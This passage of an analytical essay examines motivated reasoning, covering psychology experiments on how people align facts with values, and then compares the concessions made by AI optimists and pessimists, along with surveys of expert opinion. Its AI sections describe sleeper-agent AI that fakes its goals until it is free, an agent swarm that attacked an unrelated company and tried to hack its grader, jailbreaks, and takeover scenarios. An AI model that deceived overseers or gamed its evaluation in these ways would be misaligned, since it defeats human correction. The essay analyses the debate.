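The survey result is better confirmed than the experiment. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage. They also cite a 2015 study by Ames and Lee, whose participants read about a terrorist plot that interrogators had foiled with both coerced and voluntary information. Participants who found harsh interrogation morally acceptable thought the coerced information was more valuable. But the participants already differed in their moral views, so the study can't show which belief came first. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, Liu and Ditto were especially disheartened that people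 who had strong moral convictions and thought themselves knowledgeable were more likely to cite facts in support of their morals.

If people support execution because they believe it deters crime, evidence against deterrence should weaken that support. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* describes four preregistered experiments with Japanese supporters of the death penalty, some of whom supported it as deserved retribution and others for different reasons. An essay denying that the death penalty deters crime changed neither group's attitudes. This result would be expected if deterrence were one of Jervis's excess reasons, but participants may simply have disbelieved the essay. In one experiment, both groups became less favourable to the death penalty after reading that 4.1% of convictions were false, which suggests their attitudes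 were not fixed, but a further experiment on false convictions did not confirm this.

People also pick up beliefs from those around them. *What is right is right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, describes three processes that shape political beliefs about facts. People attach moral significance to an issue, they construct factual justifications for their moral view, and their social group reinforces the result. A person could therefore hold a whole argument package without adjusting any of its beliefs herself, because other people had already made those beliefs fit together.

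### Risks and benefits

People who think a technology is risky tend to think it is not very useful. This link puzzled researchers, because society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that the link depended on a person's general feeling about the technology. Slovic and others later proposed the affect heuristic to explain it.

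Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested this heuristic in two studies. In the first, they put people under time pressure to leave less room for analysis, and the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In the second, they gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, and ratings of the other tended to move in the opposite direction.

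Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. Each then read a description of all three that stressed high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, and rated them again. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for instance, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or for running motors. Efendic and colleagues again found a strong inverse link between perceived risks and benefits, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not change their estimate of its risks.

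The replication confirms that information about one attribute can change judgments of the other. But Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed that feelings cause this change, and that a purely cognitive explanation remains possible. They also cite a 2019 study that failed to find the link.

Rational reasoning could sometimes produce the same pattern. Good engineering might make a power station both safer and more productive, so evidence of one would be evidence of the other. Some participants may also have understood "beneficial" to mean beneficial after subtracting the risks, so a riskier technology would deserve a lower rating. Neither explanation fits every case, though. For example, learning that uranium is more toxic than one thought is no reason to think that a reactor generates less electricity.

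### Evidence that points both ways

In the best-known experiment on how people evaluate mixed evidence, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The experimenters had invented both studies, and they varied which research method went with which result. Students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, which the experimenters called "biased assimilation". Many students also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinion, so the two sides reported moving further apart after seeing the same evidence.

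Rating the agreeable study more highly can be perfectly rational. Suppose that a woman is 80% sure that execution deters murder, and thinks that any given study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is equally likely to report either result. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound | study reports deterrence) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

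P(sound | study reports no deterrence) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

She is right to think the first study more than twice as likely to be sound as the second, just as a chemist is right to suspect a thermometer that shows water boiling at 60 degrees. But the two studies are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so she should still be 80% sure of her view on deterrence.

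She would go wrong if she forgot where the 62% and the 29% came from. If she treats them as facts about the quality of the research and revises her opinion to match, she becomes 90% sure. She has then counted her belief in deterrence twice, once when she graded the studies and again as her starting point. This is a numerical example of the last step of the coherence shift. Each judgment may be defensible when she makes it, but she errs when she uses it as independent support for the belief that produced it.

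In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly discusses two people who disagree about deterrence and defends some of their behaviour. Someone who examines an unwelcome study more closely may find real faults in it, which give her a good reason to trust it less. She would still need to remember that she didn't look as hard for faults in the study she welcomed.

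The students' reported change of opinion is weaker evidence than their ratings of the studies. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked them how their views had changed, and people may say they are more convinced when their views haven't moved. Guess and Coppock (2020) exactly replicated the 1979 experiment and also ran three large survey experiments. In the survey experiments, they found no sign that evidence against people's views strengthens those views. People can therefore be biased in how they rate evidence and still shift their views slightly towards what it supports.

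### When people acknowledge trade-offs

In a model published in 1986, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that people admit a choice has downsides mainly when it sets two of their own values against each other and they care about both to a similar degree. For example, a voter who values liberty far more than equality can support lower taxes and hardly notice a conflict, but a voter who values them about equally will notice it. When Tetlock compared students' rankings of values with what they wrote about public policy, students who ranked the conflicting values close together wrote in a more qualified way.

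People's reasoning also depends on the audience they expect. In an experiment published in 1983, Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on controversial issues such as capital punishment and defence spending. Those who expected to justify their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know gave more weight to both sides. Those who knew the person's opinions tended to shift their own views towards that person's. A writer with a friendly readership is in the same situation as this second group.

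People can also lose others' respect just by considering a trade-off. Liu and colleagues cite Tetlock, among others, for the view that people treat certain acts and objects as sacred and so exempt them from ordinary trade-offs. In an experiment that Tetlock and several colleagues published in 2000, readers judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and saving the hospital a large sum of money. They thought less of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. They respected him more for taking a long time when he had to choose between two boys. An advocate who believes that lives are at stake may therefore avoid mentioning her policy's drawbacks, expecting readers to think less of her for weighing them.

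### Candidates with conflicting positions

Baron designed his 2009 study so that almost any loyal Republican or Democrat would have a conflict to report. His 171 subjects, mostly Americans between 21 and 77, filled in an online questionnaire shortly after the 2004 presidential election. They compared two imaginary candidates on each of 36 pages. One candidate was conservative on a moral issue, such as abortion or gay marriage, and liberal on a non-moral one, such as taxes or health insurance. The other took the opposite position on both. The 36 pages covered every pairing of six moral issues with six non-moral ones. On each page, subjects said which candidate they preferred and then which candidate each of the two issues favoured.

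If belief overkill occurs, a subject who likes a candidate's stand on abortion should become a little more favourable to his stand on taxes. Baron tested this by predicting a subject's answer about taxes from her answers about abortion on the five other pages where it came up. Correlating the two answers on one page would not be enough, because some people tick the same box twice. The other five pages paired abortion with other non-moral issues, so a habit of repeating the last answer could not create the link.

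He found an effect in both directions. When a subject's view of the moral issue was one point more favourable, on a scale from −2 to 2, her judgment of the non-moral issue rose by 0.094 of a point. The reverse effect was 0.011 of a point and was borderline significant. At the larger rate, moving from one end of the scale to the other on abortion would shift the judgment on taxes by less than 0.4 of a point. Less than 6% of judgments were complete reversals, in which a position that usually counted against a candidate counted in his favour, or vice versa. When subjects strongly preferred a candidate, 83% of the reversals favoured that candidate.

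Some of this small effect could be reasonable. A voter who agrees with a candidate about abortion might conclude that he has good judgment and so be more inclined to trust his tax policy. Baron's method can't distinguish that inference from a wish to avoid conflict.

On average, subjects reported a conflict between the two issues on only a third of the pages. This seems low given the design, but it doesn't measure bias directly, because a person who opposes abortion and wants higher taxes on the rich would honestly report no conflict between those two issues, as would anybody with no opinion on one of them. Comparing subjects gives better evidence. Those who reported fewer conflicts showed more belief overkill, and the relationship was clear once Baron allowed for the tendency of people who hurried to give the same answer to both questions.

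Baron also looked for the pattern in surveys of American voters from 1972 and 2004. Positive correlations in the table mean that the more conservative answers went together.

| Pair of questions | 1972 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion and party | −0.050 | 0.192 |
| Abortion and government help with jobs | −0.025 | 0.119 |
| Abortion and government health insurance | 0.063 | 0.101 |

In 1972 a person's view on abortion barely predicted her party or her view on jobs. By 2004 it weakly predicted both, while the change in its link to views on health insurance was too small to be sure of. Baron attributes the shift to opponents of abortion who joined the Republicans because of that issue and then accepted the party's economic positions, on which they would otherwise have been neutral. If people had only moved to the party that matched their existing views, views on abortion would have become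 more closely linked to party, but not to views on jobs. Some people must therefore have changed their opinions, or new voters must have brought different combinations of opinions. The surveys questioned different people each year, so they can't show how many individuals changed in the way Baron describes. Voters may also have learned the combination from party leaders without feeling any conflict that needed resolving.

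The shifts in the libel case were much larger than those in Baron's study. Students who began about half a point apart on an eleven-point scale ended three points apart. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the students had no settled opinion about Quest, whereas many of Baron's subjects had probably held views on abortion and taxes for years. Baron suggests that some attitudes are too strong for such effects to change. If so, belief overkill should shape opinions most on questions that are new to a person and hard to judge.

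People also differ greatly in how much conflict they accept. Baron voted for the Democrats in 2000 and 2004 while preferring the Republican position on free trade, school vouchers and limits on lawsuits. A quarter of his subjects reported a conflict on at most 7% of pages, and another quarter on at least 56%. The experiments give good reason to believe the tendency exists, but it is often small. An average over such varied people is also a poor guide to whether any one of them has adjusted her reasons to fit her conclusion.

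## What AI optimists and pessimists grant to the other side in print

AI optimists and pessimists have both argued their cases in print, so readers can check which counterconsiderations each author accepts. The comparison below puts the same ten questions to every text:

- How soon will powerful AI arrive?
- How abruptly will its abilities grow?
- Does training give AI systems the goals their developers intend?
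- Is the behaviour of present models reassuring?
- Would people notice failures in time?
- Does AI help attackers more than defenders?
- Can companies and states coordinate?
- Are regulators competent?
- How much good would a delay prevent?
- Would restrictions concentrate power?

An author uses a consideration in a text if she offers it as a reason for her conclusion, and grants it if she writes that it favours the other side. If she does neither, the text is silent on it. Silence is not denial, since she may have left the point out because she accepts it, has never thought about it or is writing about a different subject.

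This sample was chosen for well-known authors with very different views, so it can't show how many optimists or pessimists reject every point against their view, or which camp does so more often.

### Forecasts and policies

The marks depend on whether an author is defending a forecast, such as "catastrophe is likely," or a policy, such as "development should slow." The last two questions on the list concern policy. A delayed cure doesn't make an AI takeover less likely, so an author who only makes a forecast has no reason to mention one.

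If companies and governments can't cooperate, they will probably race one another, which makes a catastrophe more likely, but they are also less likely to keep an agreement to slow down. Evidence of poor coordination therefore supports a pessimist's belief that catastrophe is likely while weakening her case for a treaty. Someone who wants to build quickly because China will not stop has a similar problem, since that rivalry is also a reason to expect carelessness.

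The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, is a conditional forecast about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say that humanity is able to halt AI development and could, with a lot more time, put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely. Both statements make catastrophe less certain and a ban more attractive. They add that someone who puts the chance of extinction at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. Their policy could therefore still be justified even if a good part of their argument about AI were wrong.

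### The other authors

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, makes the most sweeping case for building AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) argues that AI can improve everything people care about, and answers a series of fears about it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, defend a narrower claim in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. They say that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse.

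Other authors have more mixed lists. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists holes in the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls on the industry, including his own firm, to improve its models more slowly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has no row in the tables because his views come from several texts.

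| Text | Conclusion | Uses | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, supplement | Superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone | Training | Coordination |
| Andreessen | Companies should build AI as fast as they can | Training, coordination, regulators, cost of delay, concentration of power | Attackers |
| Belrose and Pope | AI is about 1% likely to cause human extinction | Training, present models | None clearly |
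| Narayanan and Kapoor | Drastic restrictions are a mistake | How soon, how abruptly, defenders, concentration of power | None clearly in 2025 |
| Grace | The usual argument for catastrophe has gaps | Training, present models | Training, in one case |
| Alexander | Extinction is less likely than survival | How abruptly, present models, defenders, coordination | Training, noticing failures |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies should slow down | How soon, how abruptly, training, present models | Coordination, regulators, cost of delay |

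A consideration that does not appear in a row is one on which the text is silent or says too little to classify.

Authors with moderate conclusions grant more to the other side than those with extreme ones, but this doesn't prove that they reason better. Someone who finds weighty considerations on both sides should end up with a moderate estimate, while finding one decisive argument should lead to an estimate near 0% or 100% and leave little to concede. Yudkowsky's maxim doesn't count against a lopsided forecast, since it applies only to policies.

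### Whether training gives AI the intended goals

Most of the disagreement concerns training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods give people very little ability to choose the future an AI system steers towards, and that most of the futures it could steer towards are bad. They compare hopeful stories about AI with stories in which exactly eight whales, all purple, exist two hundred years from now. Anyone could write many such stories, but in their view the outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless the dominant forces in the world are trying to bring it about.

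Training is meant to produce a specific outcome, so the comparison leaves open how well it works. Belrose and Pope think it works very well, partly because developers can read and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they also attacked the step from "most directions are bad" to "training will probably pick a bad one". Most networks that fit a set of training examples would do badly on new ones, yet the networks that training produces usually do well.

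In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, which he wrote after skimming that essay, Soares granted part of its argument. He said that having a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, "is reason for hope", but he thought the slow pace of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside networks, undermined that hope.

Belrose and Pope conceded less when they discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A comment on Byrnes's post quotes their remark that some people take jailbreaks as a sign that AI is hard to control. They reject this argument because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. The user does gain control, but a company that trained its model to refuse to explain nerve agents has lost some control when the model explains them. Their argument works only by switching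 from the developer's control to the user's.

Grace asks whether the distance between the values an AI system learns and the human values its developers wanted is small enough. It need not be zero, because people's values also differ and most people would accept a future that somebody else had shaped. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. For example, an AI system whose goals left out boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks wrong too, but AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a great many examples should make smaller errors.

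Grace then grants the pessimists an important exception. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developers want until it is free to pursue its own. If this problem is real, she writes, the system's values could be almost anything, and d is probably unacceptably large.

Alexander bases his case for pessimism on the same possibility. He imagines an AI system trained to make cake that, through a quirk of training, really wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this desire 94%, and a strange crystal satisfies it 99.9%. The system knows that people would switch it off if it started making crystals, so it acts as a sleeper agent, baking cakes while it waits. Alexander had hoped that moderately clever AI systems would help people control cleverer ones. He accepts that this plan fails if the helpers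 are sleeper agents, because they could offer a solution to alignment that is convincing, easy to use and wrong.

Andreessen rejects the question altogether. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, quotes his claim that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive." This inference is weak because a chess program isn't alive either, yet it reliably steers towards checkmate. Pessimists are worried about where a system steers, whether or not it wants anything. If Andreessen were right, he wouldn't need to discuss how abruptly AI will improve or whether anybody would notice a system with bad goals, which may explain why he says so little about either.

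Amodei takes AI's dangers much more seriously than Andreessen does, but he also dismisses part of the pessimists' argument. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he attributed to them a "hidden assumption" that an AI system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A reader commenting on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, objects that this is a conclusion that pessimists have argued for carefully. The objection has some merit, because calling a conclusion an assumption lets an opponent avoid answering the argument for it.

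### Speed and warning signs

Alexander considers six questions that separate optimists from pessimists, and he leans towards optimism on four. He expects AI systems to become single-minded only gradually, and to be able to do useful alignment research before they can make secret bargains with one another. He also thinks that people will be able to check at least some of the systems' solutions, and that progress will continue without a sudden jump. He takes no clear side on how easily an AI system could invent a superweapon. He is "not too optimistic" that people would respond sensibly after catching a few sleeper agents, and imagines them deciding that one cake-making robot went mad and that all the others are surely fine.

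Alexander's four-to-one split would be unremarkable even if his five questions were unrelated, since five fair coins split four to one, in one direction or the other, 31% of the time. But the questions are closely related, because a sudden jump in ability would leave no time for helpful AI systems to do alignment research or for people to learn from early failures. Alexander acknowledges this, warning that the speed of progress matters more than its fifth place on his list suggests. Two years later he and four others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and progress becomes very abrupt.

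Abrupt progress is also the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. His second reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program grading them. He grants that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

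Amodei is much less generous to the people who wanted a pause in 2023. He thinks the idea "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He says slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight, so he thinks extra time is worth having now. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but a pause has other uses. Governments could have spent the time drafting laws, and Amodei names public deliberation as one thing more time would allow today.

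Someone can believe that powerful AI is far away and still think that AI is dangerous. Marcus signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, although he doubted that language models would ever lead to human-level intelligence, a doubt that optimists often treat as a reason to relax. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published the same month, he argued that unreliable chatbots could do serious harm without being very intelligent, for example in the hands of criminals. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he again criticises the industry's claims and calls for strict regulation. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) similarly calls the evidence that AI is heading for superintelligence flimsy, and fears that people who expect superintelligence will trust brittle systems with jobs they can't do.

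Narayanan and Kapoor draw comfort from slow change, but they concede that they "cannot be certain" of their predictions. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and do not try to quantify probabilities. Someone could accept their whole forecast and still think there was a 20% chance of catastrophe, because the outcomes that worry pessimists may be far from the median.

### Attackers and defenders

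Andreessen's clearest concession concerns misuse. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he says he agrees with the fifth of the fears he set out to answer. He first calls it close to a tautology, since people can use any tool for good or bad and have done so since fire and rocks. That general point would concede little on its own, but he also says there is "no question" that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm.

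Andreessen still rejects a ban. He argues that plutonium is hard to get, while AI is only mathematics and code and is already out in the world. Like Sidney Hook on nuclear testing, he admits a harm and keeps his policy. But Hook thought the benefits of testing were worth the harm, whereas Andreessen says here that a ban would not work. A critic of Andreessen would therefore need different evidence, showing that governments can restrict AI, perhaps by controlling the specialised chips it needs.

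Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. In 2025 they argued mainly against attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in their newsletter, grants such attempts limited value because, done well, they could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. The essay also accepts American export controls on chips as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. But it puts the gap between the most advanced AI and what the public can use at a few months at most, and concludes that resilience is more urgent. This estimate makes the concession easy to test, because the argument for putting resilience first would be much weaker if restrictions turned out to delay attackers by three years.

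Both Alexander and Amodei expect AI to help defenders too. In Alexander's example, AI systems warn people in 2050 that somebody could turn a certain virus into a superpathogen, and millions of others then work on vaccines before any system is both able and willing to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. An optimist could cite that sentence to argue against slowing down.

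### The costs of slowing down

Amodei opens his September essay with the harm a slower pace might do. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, even a short delay would lead to many deaths. He also grants that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult, and that agreement with authoritarian governments may be much harder.

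Amodei has little faith that governments will act quickly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his conclusion that AI companies should set standards voluntarily while they wait for laws. Slow legislators are a drawback for anyone who wants regulation, and Amodei admits this and adjusts his plan to allow for it.

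Amodei rejects the case for a complete stop. In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on both whether a pause is possible and whether it would be good. He may be right about both, but people often say that what they oppose is also impossible, so each claim needs separate evidence. Amodei does say what would change his mind, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

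Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei on two points and argues each separately. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he first argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States's lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably need an international agreement. He then argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. He grants that the plan could fail. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

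Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in Amodei's concern about China. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, and also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI system powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. The two fears can be consistent if AI becomes decisive in war before it becomes uncontrollable. Still, a national lead is worth less the more weight a person gives to loss of control.

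Almost all of Andreessen's policy arguments favour speed. In his essay, he calls developing AI a moral obligation and expects it to bring new medicines and ways to solve climate change. He also argues that campaigns for regulation tend to end with a few large companies writing the rules and shutting out their competitors. According to Fudzilla, he worries that failing to pursue AI with maximum force and speed would give ground to China. He does not weigh these points against the dangers of a hurried race. Later in 2023, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* described preventable deaths that result from slowing AI as a form of murder, which leaves little room for trade-offs. His firm, a16z, reissued a podcast about the original essay in January 2026, and it still calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced in its notes for *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

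### The clearest concessions and refusals

| Text | Clearest concession | Clearest refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, supplement | Humanity can halt AI development, and with a lot more time might build superintelligence safely | AI systems "won't care about us even a little" |
| Andreessen | AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments | AI has no goals, because it is not alive |
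| Belrose and Pope | Extinction is "a tail risk worth considering" | Jailbreaks are no sign that AI is hard to control |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They cannot be certain of their predictions | Drastic measures would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology |
| Grace | If training creates systems that fake their goals, their values are probably unacceptable | The fragility of value doesn't show that small errors are disastrous |
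| Alexander | People may shrug off the first AI systems they catch deceiving them | AI that could kill everyone will probably arrive after AI that could help prevent it |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits | Pausing AI in 2023 made little sense |

Some of these concessions are more informative than others. Almost any author can say that the future is uncertain, or that a risk isn't quite zero, without giving up any arguments. Andreessen's admission about terrorists is more specific. It identifies a harm he expects, so a reader can ask how large that harm would have to be before he changed his policy.

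### Why a one-sided text may not show a one-sided belief

Some of these authors wrote to influence a public argument. Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Pope said in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* that he and others were preparing resources to advance the view that AI does not doom humanity. Someone who thinks the public has heard only one side has a reason to present the other and let readers weigh the two. Money may also matter, since Andreessen invests in technology companies and Amodei runs one.

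Salvaggio describes similar pressures at meetings on AI policy, where officials have so little time that the people who brief them rely on shorthand that will move them to act. He has heard participants apologise for sounding sceptical before they raise a doubt, and he thinks that apologising makes them more credible. He describes the people worried about AI risk as well-meaning experts and attributes none of this to fraud. If he is right, though, people will express fewer doubts in published documents and public remarks than they actually have.

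Other texts look one-sided because they answer objections one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they give so many counterarguments because people keep asking the same questions, and that they never meant to overwhelm anybody with pessimism. A reader of the whole supplement to their book sees one hopeful idea after another fail, but these ideas are not a random sample, because an objection that had persuaded Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed the book and needed no answer. They also say that their answers all echo each other. If the answers do share one root, their agreement is less surprising.

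Limited scope explains some of the other omissions. Belrose and Pope said they would address the pessimists' arguments in a separate document, as the comment on Byrnes's post notes. Their essay was a list of reasons for optimism, so readers could not fault it for leaving those arguments out. That plan does not excuse how they handled jailbreaks, though, since they chose to discuss them.

A reader who took Grace's essay as a full account of her beliefs could badly misjudge them. Nearly everything in it counts against the argument for catastrophe. But Grace warns at the start that a gap in the argument isn't necessarily unfillable, and that she might even think it can probably be filled. She concludes that it's reasonable to worry about AI, though she doesn't see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Four months later she published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, in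 which she argued that people worried about AI had dismissed that option too quickly.

Authors may also concede more in less formal settings. Soares's remark that the weights are a reason for hope comes from a short note he wrote because a friend had asked for his quick reaction, when he wasn't trying to persuade a general audience. A fair test of belief overkill would therefore include an author's letters, interviews and comments as well as the main text, or involve asking the author about the points he left out.

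### Whether admitting counterarguments persuades people

Concessions don't always make a text more convincing, so an advocate may leave them out for tactical reasons, which makes their absence less revealing. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) combined dozens of experiments comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones. Both found that messages that mentioned an opposing argument and refuted it were, on average, somewhat more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while messages that mentioned it without refuting it were somewhat less persuasive.

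Advertising is a partial exception. O'Keefe found that advertisements which admitted a drawback without refuting it were more credible than one-sided ones and no less persuasive. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found that such admissions made the source more credible. But an advertiser can choose a minor drawback, such as a limited range of colours. The drawbacks in the AI debate include human extinction and millions of avoidable deaths from disease, and few of the experiments dealt with anything comparable.

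These averages suggest that a persuasive writer should raise many counterarguments and grant few of them, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. A writer might produce such a text because she has convinced herself that every consideration is on her side, or because she knows how to argue. The research also makes concessions harder to interpret. Admitting a small weakness can make an author seem more trustworthy, so writers may choose their concessions, like their omissions, to persuade.

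A concession can also put off readers who disagree with it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. A reader who fears that Amodei's caution will slow medical research might find the same opening reassuring.

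## What surveys show about how AI beliefs go together

A handful of published essays can't show how common complete argument packages are. Surveys reach far more people, and anonymous respondents have less reason to hide their doubts. To measure how often people reject every counterconsideration, researchers would need to ask each respondent about many separate considerations, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether people could switch it off and how much good a delay would prevent. They could then count the respondents whose answers all favoured one conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest, with a survey of AI experts, but it doesn't report this count, and neither do the main results of the larger surveys of AI researchers.

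Most surveys ask for a probability of catastrophe, which reveals little about a person's reasons. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. A reader replied that some of the low forecasts must allow for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Someone who says 1% for that reason may agree with the pessimists about everything except how governments will respond.

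Totals from separate questions can also mislead. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025. In that poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people apparently fear AI and like it at the same time, which is the opposite of what the affect heuristic would lead one to expect. But the second figure covers only people who had used a chatbot. If they made up a share u of all adults, the smallest possible overlap between the two groups is

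0.53 + 0.85u − 1

which is above zero only if u is more than 55%. If half of all adults had tried a chatbot, both totals could be correct without a single person giving both answers. The real overlap is almost certainly much larger, but only the individual answers could show its size.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in or studied machine learning, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Field based the questions on 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had asked AI experts about existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections and turned the top nine into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI (artificial general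 intelligence) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
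| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

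Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off and that others exaggerate the risks. The rest see it as an uncontrollable agent and tend to think that it will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The correlations behind this conclusion are modest. People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation 0.33), that safety work wastes time (0.30), that people can always turn AI off (0.23) and that AI will be a tool without goals (0.22). They were less likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI (−0.31) or that drives for self-preservation will emerge (−0.29). A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation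 in an answer, so knowing one of a respondent's opinions would help only slightly in guessing another.

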